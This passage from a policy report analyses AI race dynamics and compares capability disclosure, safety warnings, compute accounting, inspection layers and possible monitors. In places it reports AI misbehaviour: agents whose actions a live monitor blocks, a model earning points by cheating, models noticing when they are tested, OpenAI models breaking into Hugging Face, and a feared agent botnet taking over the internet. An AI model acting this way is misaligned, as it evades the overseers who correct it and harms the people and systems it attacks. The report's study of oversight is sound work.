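In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins, so the smallest advantage decides everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with one that leaves room for luck. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. If the states' performances are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

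e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

Revealing capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. If states learn that their capabilities are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain by cutting safety and the stronger one has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity (0.9) and µ = 1.44, private information is more dangerous when decisiveness is below about 6, and public information is more dangerous when it is above that.

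Luck reduces the danger most in close races. Two states that know they are equally capable also perform nearly equally, so even a little luck makes it doubtful that cutting safety further will bring victory, and both quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mostly from weak states that cut safety because they assume they are behind, and a little more luck hardly changes their decision.

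Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum that revealing capabilities does no harm unless the race is highly decisive. They point out that leading AI companies were publishing capability results while still investing significantly in safety, contrary to what the Armstrong model predicts. They caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

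Nobody has measured m for AI, and it may rise as the technology matures. In 1939–40, when physicists were still publishing on fission, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this certainty led it to spend more on speed relative to safety. If AI follows the same course, publishing information about developers' capabilities could help early in the race but do harm near its end.

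The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use illustrate their model but can't test it. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as an example of the danger of secrecy between rivals who seem far apart, and the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, as an example of the danger of openness between rivals who are close. But in both cases the United States thought it was behind and sped up, and the evidence is mostly about speed, with little on how much safety it gave up.

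Using clinical trial data, Zhang (2023) found that drug companies invested less in a therapeutic area after a strong rival disclosed starting an early trial there, and more after a weak rival did. This fits the idea that news of a big lead discourages pursuit, but the finding concerns research spending, which may rise or fall without any change in safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer. Disaster risk rises regardless of what the states know about each other. This version probably describes AI better, because a company that is behind can still have a serious accident.

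### Warnings that reveal progress

A developer can also reveal its position in the race by publishing a safety warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning lets others prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival will also take the warning as a sign that the laboratory has made progress. The rival then decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up.

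Ding's numerical example can be restated in terms of 1,000 projects. Of these, 200 have found a danger, and 140 of those (70 percent) are advanced. Of the 800 that have found none, 80 are advanced. By speeding up, the rival gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced, because the rival can still catch up, and nothing otherwise. Either way it loses 3, plus another 3 in accident risk once the danger is confirmed. Without any news, the chance that the laboratory is advanced is 22 percent, so the rival keeps to its plan. After a confirmed danger, it speeds up only if it puts that chance at 60 percent or more.

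Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the laboratory, and the cost of preparing it is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1, because the advanced one has a more valuable lead.

1. If the rival never sped up, any laboratory with a cost below 4 would warn. Then 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so speeding up would pay.
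2. If the rival always sped up, advanced laboratories would warn only when the cost was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Only 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so speeding up would not pay.
3. In equilibrium the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. This makes 18 percent of the advanced laboratories that have found a danger warn, and 28 percent of the others. Exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent.

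A laboratory with a preparation cost of 3 publishes its evidence if it is less advanced but withholds the same evidence if it is advanced. The most capable developers are the most likely to withhold their findings, which may be the ones others most need.

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of the leader's progress would discourage the rival, as a strong competitor's disclosures did in Zhang's data.

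### Subsidies and confidential reports

A government might pay laboratories to report dangers. In Ding's example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that speeds up in response raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce accidents only if the rival speeds up less than 75 percent of the time. The table shows the effects of raising the reward. Percentages of laboratories are based on those that have found a danger, and the change in accident risk is an average over all projects.

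| Reward for warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Others that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

A moderate reward encourages useful warnings, but a large one leads to so much acceleration that accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn. This change would be hard to notice from the warnings alone, because in the first three rows 60 percent of them come from advanced laboratories and all of them are true.

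A confidential channel works much better in this example. Suppose a laboratory can report to defenders without the rival knowing, but the report reaches fewer of them and lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. With the reward at 3.25, the rival now speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, down from 61 percent. If the rival sped up more often, advanced laboratories would switch to the confidential channel, and public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, which aren't worth chasing. About 31 percent of the advanced laboratories that find a danger now report it, and a third of those that report do so confidentially. The average reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 points.

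Voluntary public warnings are certain to lower accident risk if the laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would harm it too. The laboratory pays to prepare the warning and may lose ground to its rival, so it will warn only if the warning prevents more accident risk than the rival's acceleration adds. The reduction is no longer certain if the laboratory also gains publicity, a subsidy or legal protection, or if the warning protects its own users while the acceleration endangers other people.

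Publicity is hard to exclude in practice. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding cites this as a warning that also advertises an advance, but the example doesn't isolate the effect in the theoretical model, because Anthropic published benchmark results alongside the warning. Public records also don't show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule in response.

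There is clearer evidence that news of a rival's progress can set off a burst of work. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. It started work on all the open ones that day, and a group of about 10,000 of its AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on September 5. OpenAI then learned that the rumour concerned an Anthropic employee and a New York University professor, who had solved a related but different problem about the Euler equations.

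OpenAI was reacting to the rumour, but it also wanted to try out a much-improved model, and it reports that it kept its usual safeguards. Still, the episode shows that a developer without a monitor may act on rumours about its rivals. If those rumours exaggerate the rivals' progress, like the ones the US Air Force acted on in 1957, an accurate report could calm the developer down.

### Capability information and compliance information

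All three models are about learning how capable or advanced a rival is, whereas shared monitoring is meant to establish whether the rival keeps to an agreed safety practice. Information about capability changes what a developer thinks it could gain by cutting safety, while information about compliance changes how likely it thinks its rival is to cut safety. Teams in Armstrong's model have no doubt about compliance, because in equilibrium each correctly predicts how a rival of any given capability will behave. The model therefore gives no reason to hide compliance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and warn that secrecy about capabilities might undermine the trust such agreements need.

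The model can be extended to show the effect of information about compliance. Suppose the capability gap is still 0.1, as in the close race, but enmity is lowered to 0.5. With public capabilities and no agreement, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the second team. If both kept to full safety, they would get 1 and 0.5. But the second team could then cut its safety to just under 0.9, win the race and get almost 0.9. It would still have this incentive if it could see that the leader was complying, and it might even learn from this how small a cut it needs.

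A large enough penalty removes the second team's incentive to cut precautions. The team gains at most e − Δ from cutting, which is 0.4 here, so any larger penalty that is certain to follow a cut makes full safety an equilibrium. A monitor can set the penalty without knowing the gap, because a penalty larger than e is enough for any gap. In this extension, a monitor could therefore make the race safe by checking and enforcing precautions, without telling anyone how capable the teams are.

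The race experiment described earlier offers weak evidence that people respond to conduct more consistently than to position. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated how four simple strategies would spread in that race. At their reference settings, the most successful strategy at the highest risk level starts with a safe move and then responds to its rival's last move. At the middle risk level, the most successful strategy responds in the same way but starts with an unsafe move. Both strategies need information about the rival's conduct. However, the settings that best fit the players' behaviour include a lot of randomness.

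Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, similarly distinguishes between kinds of openness. He considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly beneficial, but argues that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race closer, until no developer can win while using a safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

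### How far the two can be separated

Some agreements can't be checked without revealing capability. A pacing agreement limits how capable a model may be at a given time, so confirming compliance reveals roughly how capable the developer's model is. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, that disclosure helps because it shortens the detection lag.

Two firms that keep to such an agreement know they are level, and in Armstrong's model that is the most dangerous thing for them to know. The models disagree because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and the winner takes the whole prize, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms keep earning profits and either can respond when the other speeds up. Learning that a rival is close is therefore most dangerous when developers expect a decisive final step that nobody will have time to respond to.

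Agreements on safety practices make it easier to separate information about safety from information about capabilities, but evidence of testing often shows what the developer tested. If a developer proves that it spent four weeks checking whether a model can break into computer networks, rivals learn that it has a model worth checking and perhaps that a release is near. The test results reveal even more. To prove that it devotes 10 percent of its computing power to safety, a developer must show the monitor its total, which gives a good idea of the scale of its training. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an online proposal to keep capability research secret while publishing work on making AI safe, concedes that the two can't always be kept apart and accepts a small loss of secrecy.

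How much a report reveals depends partly on when it is issued. In Ding's example, a warning contains no information about performance, but it raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the laboratory is advanced from 22 to 60 percent, because advanced laboratories are more likely to have something to warn about. The estimate would stay at 22 percent if every developer had to report on the same date, whatever stage it had reached, the report gave only a verdict on compliance, and developers at every stage were equally likely to pass. When rules apply only above a certain capability, a report confirming that a developer has adopted the extra security required for its most dangerous models also reveals that it has such models. A verdict that the developer meets whatever rules apply to it reveals less.

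The effect of a report also depends on who receives it. If a law made every laboratory in Ding's example publish the dangers it found, 70 percent of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would speed up after every report. Each report would prevent 3 points of accident risk and add 4, so average risk would rise by 0.2 points. If the law instead required confidential reports to defenders, each report would prevent only 2 points of risk, but average risk would fall by 0.4 points. Ding also recommends pairing public warnings with mandatory confidential records, held by an oversight body or outside evaluator, which would show how many dangers laboratories find but never announce.

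## What a monitor can measure

A monitor needs evidence even if it publishes only a verdict, and evidence of safety investment is hard to interpret. Developers decide which of their own work to label "safety", and one experiment can serve both safety and capability. Training language models on human ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Fixing a training exercise that let the model earn points by cheating makes the model both more honest and more useful.

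Suppose a developer has promised to spend 10 percent of its research computing on safety. Of every 100 chip-hours, 4 go to undisputed safety research, 8 to work that serves both safety and capabilities, and 88 to work that serves only capabilities. The developer can defend any figure between 4 and 12 percent, so whether it meets the target depends on how it counts the mixed work. Even an inspector with complete records could not settle the figure unless the parties had agreed beforehand how to count that work.

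Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, define only capability research and group all other work together, so a monitor doesn't have to judge whether a project improves safety. But a developer whose capability research is limited would still gain by describing work that is partly capability research as something else.

Spending is also a poor guide to how much risk a developer has removed. Gan assumes that half of a developer's safety learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Under these assumptions, doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by 21 percent, and raising it fivefold does so by only 62 percent. The true relation could be steeper or flatter, since nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

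### Inputs, practices and outcomes

Besides the inputs to safety work, a monitor can look at a developer's practices, such as the tests it runs, and at outcomes, such as accidents.

| Measure | How an outsider could check it | How it could become an empty target |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety | Job records, chip counts, power readings | The developer fills the quota with work of little value |
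| Safety staff | Payroll, interviews | Job titles change and the work doesn't |
| Tests and reviews | Dated records, minutes, interviews | Reviews take place but never delay a release |
| Evaluation results | Repeating the test on the same model | Developers train models to do well on the test |
| Incidents | System records, reports from staff and victims | The count falls because fewer people are looking |

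Computing power is the easiest of these to check, because chips are physical objects that draw electricity and leave records, but it is also the least direct measure of the risk.

Practices are closer to the risk. An inspector can establish that four weeks of testing took place, but will find it harder to tell whether managers would have acted on a bad result. One sign is how often past reviews changed or postponed a release. Some developers promise that before they go further they will produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider such a promise easier to game than a limit on a concrete number, because somebody has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

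Outcomes matter most, but serious accidents are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A developer with a 12 percent chance of a serious accident every month would still have about a 5 percent chance of going two years without one, so two clean years are strong evidence only against monthly risks above 12 percent. Evaluation results arrive sooner, though they may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist expects models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

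No single measure in the table is a sound basis for an agreement. A monitor could check computing power continuously and use tests and incident records, which are more informative but less frequent, to see whether that computing improves safety. Even then, it would be checking whether developers follow the rule, not whether the rule achieves its purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors could prove beyond doubt that a model scored below an agreed level on a test, but someone would still have to show that this level keeps people safe.

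### Anthropic's three measurements

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own work, along with its methods, so that other developers could repeat them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own and may pass parts of them to other agents.

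The first measurement places research tasks on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to full autonomy. At the level below full autonomy, AI does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Its model Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

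By this index, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, and it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. A yearly report would quickly go out of date, since the share Claude led rose about 25 points in six months. A rival would also want someone other than Claude to grade a sample of the tasks, because Anthropic used Claude to assess Claude's own role.

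The second measurement covers two kinds of oversight. A live system checks each action an agent is about to take and can stop it. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 1 in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so most urgent reach a human reviewer.

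These counts show that the oversight systems are running, but not how much they miss. If the share of blocked actions halved next year, the agents might be attempting fewer dangerous actions, or the filter might be missing more of them. To find out which, a monitor could plant known dangerous actions and count how many the system stops. The monitor could also have people read a random sample of the transcripts that no system flagged.

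For the third measurement, Anthropic recorded how it used its computing power between July 13 and July 20, 2026, including the split between AI development and safety research. The company said it chose this measurement because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also warned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so safety research's share of computing power doesn't represent the company's total safety effort (IT之家). For example, a developer could double its safety staff without changing that share much.

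One week is a short sample, because a single large training run can dominate it. The figures also appeared 59 days after the week ended, a delay that alone would use up about two of the eight months that rivals could tolerate in the earlier repeated-game example. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations check such figures from inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, has already examined how much AI speeds up research there in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for the report's conclusions.

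### How to measure capability

A pacing agreement needs a measure of capability that every party accepts. Regulators have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is known before training begins and is relatively easy to check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a strong reason to doubt this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he wrote that improvements in algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

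backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power, since dangerous models might soon come from clusters too small for anyone to watch. A reply there by Vladimir Nesov corrected the reading. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the very largest may well have used more. It also concerns the computing that goes into one model, and a developer uses a great deal more on experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A monitor can therefore learn more from a developer's total research computing than from the size of its latest training run, though neither gives the capability of the result.

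OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well successive OpenAI models predict text and argued for comparing perplexity across developers. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and better predictors score lower. Developers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

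Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more of them when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had met a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

The published figures revealed an acceleration that outsiders hadn't been able to see. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A monitor that tracked only the length of safety tests would have missed this. The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure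 of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI says it had only a small amount of text to test on.

In reply, Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but named three problems with basing a limit on loss. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes them.

1. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
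2. A developer can make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker, at almost no cost.
3. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

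According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warns that developers waiting at a pretraining limit could use the time to find better training methods.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so the same kind of limit would restrain developers much more now.

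Losses from different companies are also hard to compare. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second would appear to have reached Pachocki's window of new abilities, while the first would appear far from it. Dividing the total by the number of characters removes this difference, but the developers would still need to test on the same text, and OpenAI measured its losses on its private code.

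Kaplan would track loss alongside finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. One measure of overall ability, Anthropic's capability index, is a modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to notes by Epoch AI, a third party, most of the tests Anthropic added are internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. An outsider can't recalculate Anthropic's scores without access to those tests.

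The two companies disagree less than the exchange may suggest. Pachocki wrote of perplexity "and other measurements", and according to Larsen and colleagues he had already listed four problems, including that developers are hard to compare and that progress outside pretraining is left out. They differ over how much weight to give a single number. Larsen and colleagues judge a loss limit worthwhile but weaker than other pacing proposals, and would include it in a larger set of rules. That seems right, because a sudden drop in loss is a useful warning, but a steady loss does not show that capability has stopped growing.

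### What happens when a monitor counts only spending

An agreement can avoid disputes about capability by regulating only safety spending, but Gan found that developers respond to a higher safety share by racing faster. The model explains precisely why, and the size of the effect can be calculated from its formulas.

Each developer in the model compares what it gains and loses from one more month of delay. With three developers, a month's delay is worthwhile to a racing developer only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. The hazard adds up the risk from month to month, so it can exceed 100 percent. The 8.3 points have three sources:

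- 0.25 because developers value later profits less.
- 0.50 because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market from its rivals.

A rule that binds everyone leaves only the first source, so developers acting together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25 points.

At the baseline, where 5 percent of computing power goes to safety research and 50 percent to capability research, a month of delay removes exactly 8.3 points of hazard. With more safety research, a month of delay removes less, so each developer speeds up until a month again removes 8.3 points or the developer has no more computing power to move to capability research. The third column of the table is derived from Gan's formulas, and the other columns are Gan's results.

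| Safety share imposed on all | Research share the racers choose | Probability of catastrophe if research stayed at 50% | Probability with the racers' response | Probability under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit in both cases. At a 25 percent safety share, developers reach the end of the dangerous period in 15.8 months instead of 18. They put all their remaining computing power, 75 percent, into research, so the effect might have been larger if they had more available. Similarly, when each unit of safety work produces 25 percent more knowledge, developers raise their research share to 61 percent, and the probability falls to 66 percent instead of 63. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels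 between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

A monitor that looked only at safety spending would report full compliance throughout, and a developer that saw only its rivals' safety figures would not learn how fast they were moving. Mandatory safety spending would still be worthwhile in this model because it reduces risk by 21 points even after developers respond to it.

A monitor could detect the response by recording how a company divides all its computing power, not just the share it spends on safety. In Dean and Larsen's proposal, each company would keep a database of all its computing work, including the chip-hours each job used, the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the model. The company would then publish the share that went to capability research. In their example, a company without pacing spends 66 percent of its computing power on capability research, while one under a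 pacing agreement spends 20 percent on it and 51 percent on serving customers.

Dean and Larsen judge that the basic version of this method couldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but that further safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent. If this means six percentage points of all computing, auditors would easily notice research rising from 50 to 75 percent of a developer's computing, but they could not reliably tell a developer that uses 5 percent for safety from one that uses none.

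The same error would be a serious problem for a very strict limit. The shared limit that is best for Gan's three developers as a group allows only 0.06 percent of computing for capability research. If all three used 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6 percent to 40 percent, and auditors with a six-point error might not detect the difference. Such a limit would need checks to confirm that capability research had almost stopped, which may be easier than measuring a small share exactly.

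### Checking computing power without trust

The measurements so far rely on a developer's own records. Rivals with good reason to distrust each other, especially companies in different countries, would want evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Baker and colleagues examined how states could get such evidence about computing work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They drew on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, and divided the problem into declared and undeclared computing.

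A developer declares its computing by reporting which models it trained, on what data and with what code. Inspectors can check this declaration by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves copies of the model as it trains, and an inspector picks random intervals between copies, reruns each from the copy at its start and compares the result with the copy at its end. If 5 percent of the intervals don't match the declaration, rerunning 60 of them gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. If only 1 percent don't match, the inspector needs about 300 for the same chance. Sampling makes the method practical, since rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original training. These figures assume that a false declaration always produces a visible mismatch, but Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for deliberately misleading code and data among the unsolved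 problems.

Inspectors also have to know that the model they test is the one the developer trained and uses. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's weights, can help because it changes if any weight changes. If the hash of the tested model matches the hash recorded at the end of training, the two are the same model. To check what customers receive, an inspector can run a sample of their requests through the tested model and compare its answers with the ones customers got. Identical models can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so the comparison needs either an agreed tolerance or tighter control over how the chips run.

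To detect undeclared computing, inspectors first have to account for all the work in known data centres. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs add up to 6.5 million, inspectors need to know whether the remaining 700,000 were idle time, repairs or undeclared work. Power readings can help, because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones. But inspectors also need a good estimate of how much power and time each declared job should have taken, and researchers are still developing these estimates.

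The inspectors must then make sure that there are no other data centres. This is a large task because the leading developers use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Perfect inspection of all five would therefore probably have left more than half unexamined. Inspectors can at least check what the five declare against outside estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing figures for the computing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division use, and a developer that declared far less than Epoch AI's estimate would need to explain the difference.

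Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, or layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone.

| Layer | What it does | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Solutions to hard security problems, and possibly replacement of existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | New devices, and for the strongest versions redesigned hardware around the chips |
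| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show whether the declared work adds up | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small trusted computing centres for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Existing agencies, though third parties can't easily check their findings |

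How soon each layer could be ready depends largely on the needs in the last column. The last three rely on people and could start almost at once. Sensors and some network taps must first be developed, manufactured and installed, but they could be fitted to existing data centres, which avoids the cost of new chips. Chip security features could eventually give the most exact evidence, but they are the furthest from ready, because chipmakers must adopt the designs and data centres may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all the technical layers until research on them has advanced considerably.

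Several imperfect layers can make up for one another if they fail for different reasons. If each of the three people-based layers had an independent 50 percent chance of revealing a large violation, together they would reveal it 87.5 percent of the time. In Table A, the penalty needed to make compliance the better choice whatever the rival does would then fall from 6 to about 3.4. Independence is doubtful, though, because all three layers work less well when only a few loyal people know about a violation. Sensors and network taps would add more than another people-based layer, because they don't depend on what anyone is willing to say.

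Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement can make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, even if the evidence shows no breach of the main rule. Nuclear inspectors have taken refusals as a sign of a worse violation. This matters for shared monitoring because a developer can block a check much faster than an inspector can prove what the developer is hiding.

Scale may be the greatest long-term difficulty. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure for current hardware, would take just under four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of that size is well within what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale. But Kaplan reports that many of the year's Claude models used considerably less computation, and a model that needs a tenth as much could be trained in the same time on 1,000 such chips, which is below the range that Baker and colleagues'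 methods cover. Checks on large clusters could then still limit how much research a leading developer does, while a smaller group trained a comparable model undetected.

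## Who does the monitoring, and what the law allows

The same records can reassure a rival or leave it uncertain, depending on who collects them and whom the collector tells. Five kinds of monitor could collect them.

| Monitor | Who pays | What it sees | Whom it tells | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Each developer for itself | Released models, public statements, rumours | Its own managers | Stop complying, or accuse the rival in public |
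| Jointly hired auditor | The developers, by contract | Whatever the contracts open to it | Every developer, if the contracts say so | Trigger a pause that the contracts provide for |
| Embedded evaluators | Donors, or the company itself | Much of what an employee sees | The public, after redactions | Publish what they found |
| National regulator | Taxpayers, or fees on developers | Whatever the law lets it demand | The government, and others if it publishes | Fine the developer or block a release |
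| International body | Member governments | Whatever members agree to open | Member governments | Report, and leave penalties to its members |

Rival developers have the strongest motive to monitor each other but the least access. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) calls it a sign of what such cooperation could do. The evaluation covered only models that were already public, and he suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased ones for fear of regulators. By the time a rival can test a released model, its developer has already decided how much safety work to do on it.

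An auditor that works for all the developers can look inside each and tell every one of them the same thing. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a pausing scheme that could work this way, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sets out its steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
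3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

In one version, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The auditor would lose only part of its income if it offended one developer, so it has less reason to be lenient than an auditor with a single client.

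A national regulator can demand records from developers and punish those that refuse, but their rivals may never learn what it finds. The US government already has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of policy advocates in September, asked President Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. If developers don't know what the government checks, they can infer little from its silence about a rival.

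An international body could cover companies in several countries, but no such body inspects AI developers today. Its powers would depend on what rival governments let it see.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators the first of three steps. He argued for acting now because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for research on controlling AI could greatly reduce the risk.

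1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access close to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
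3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

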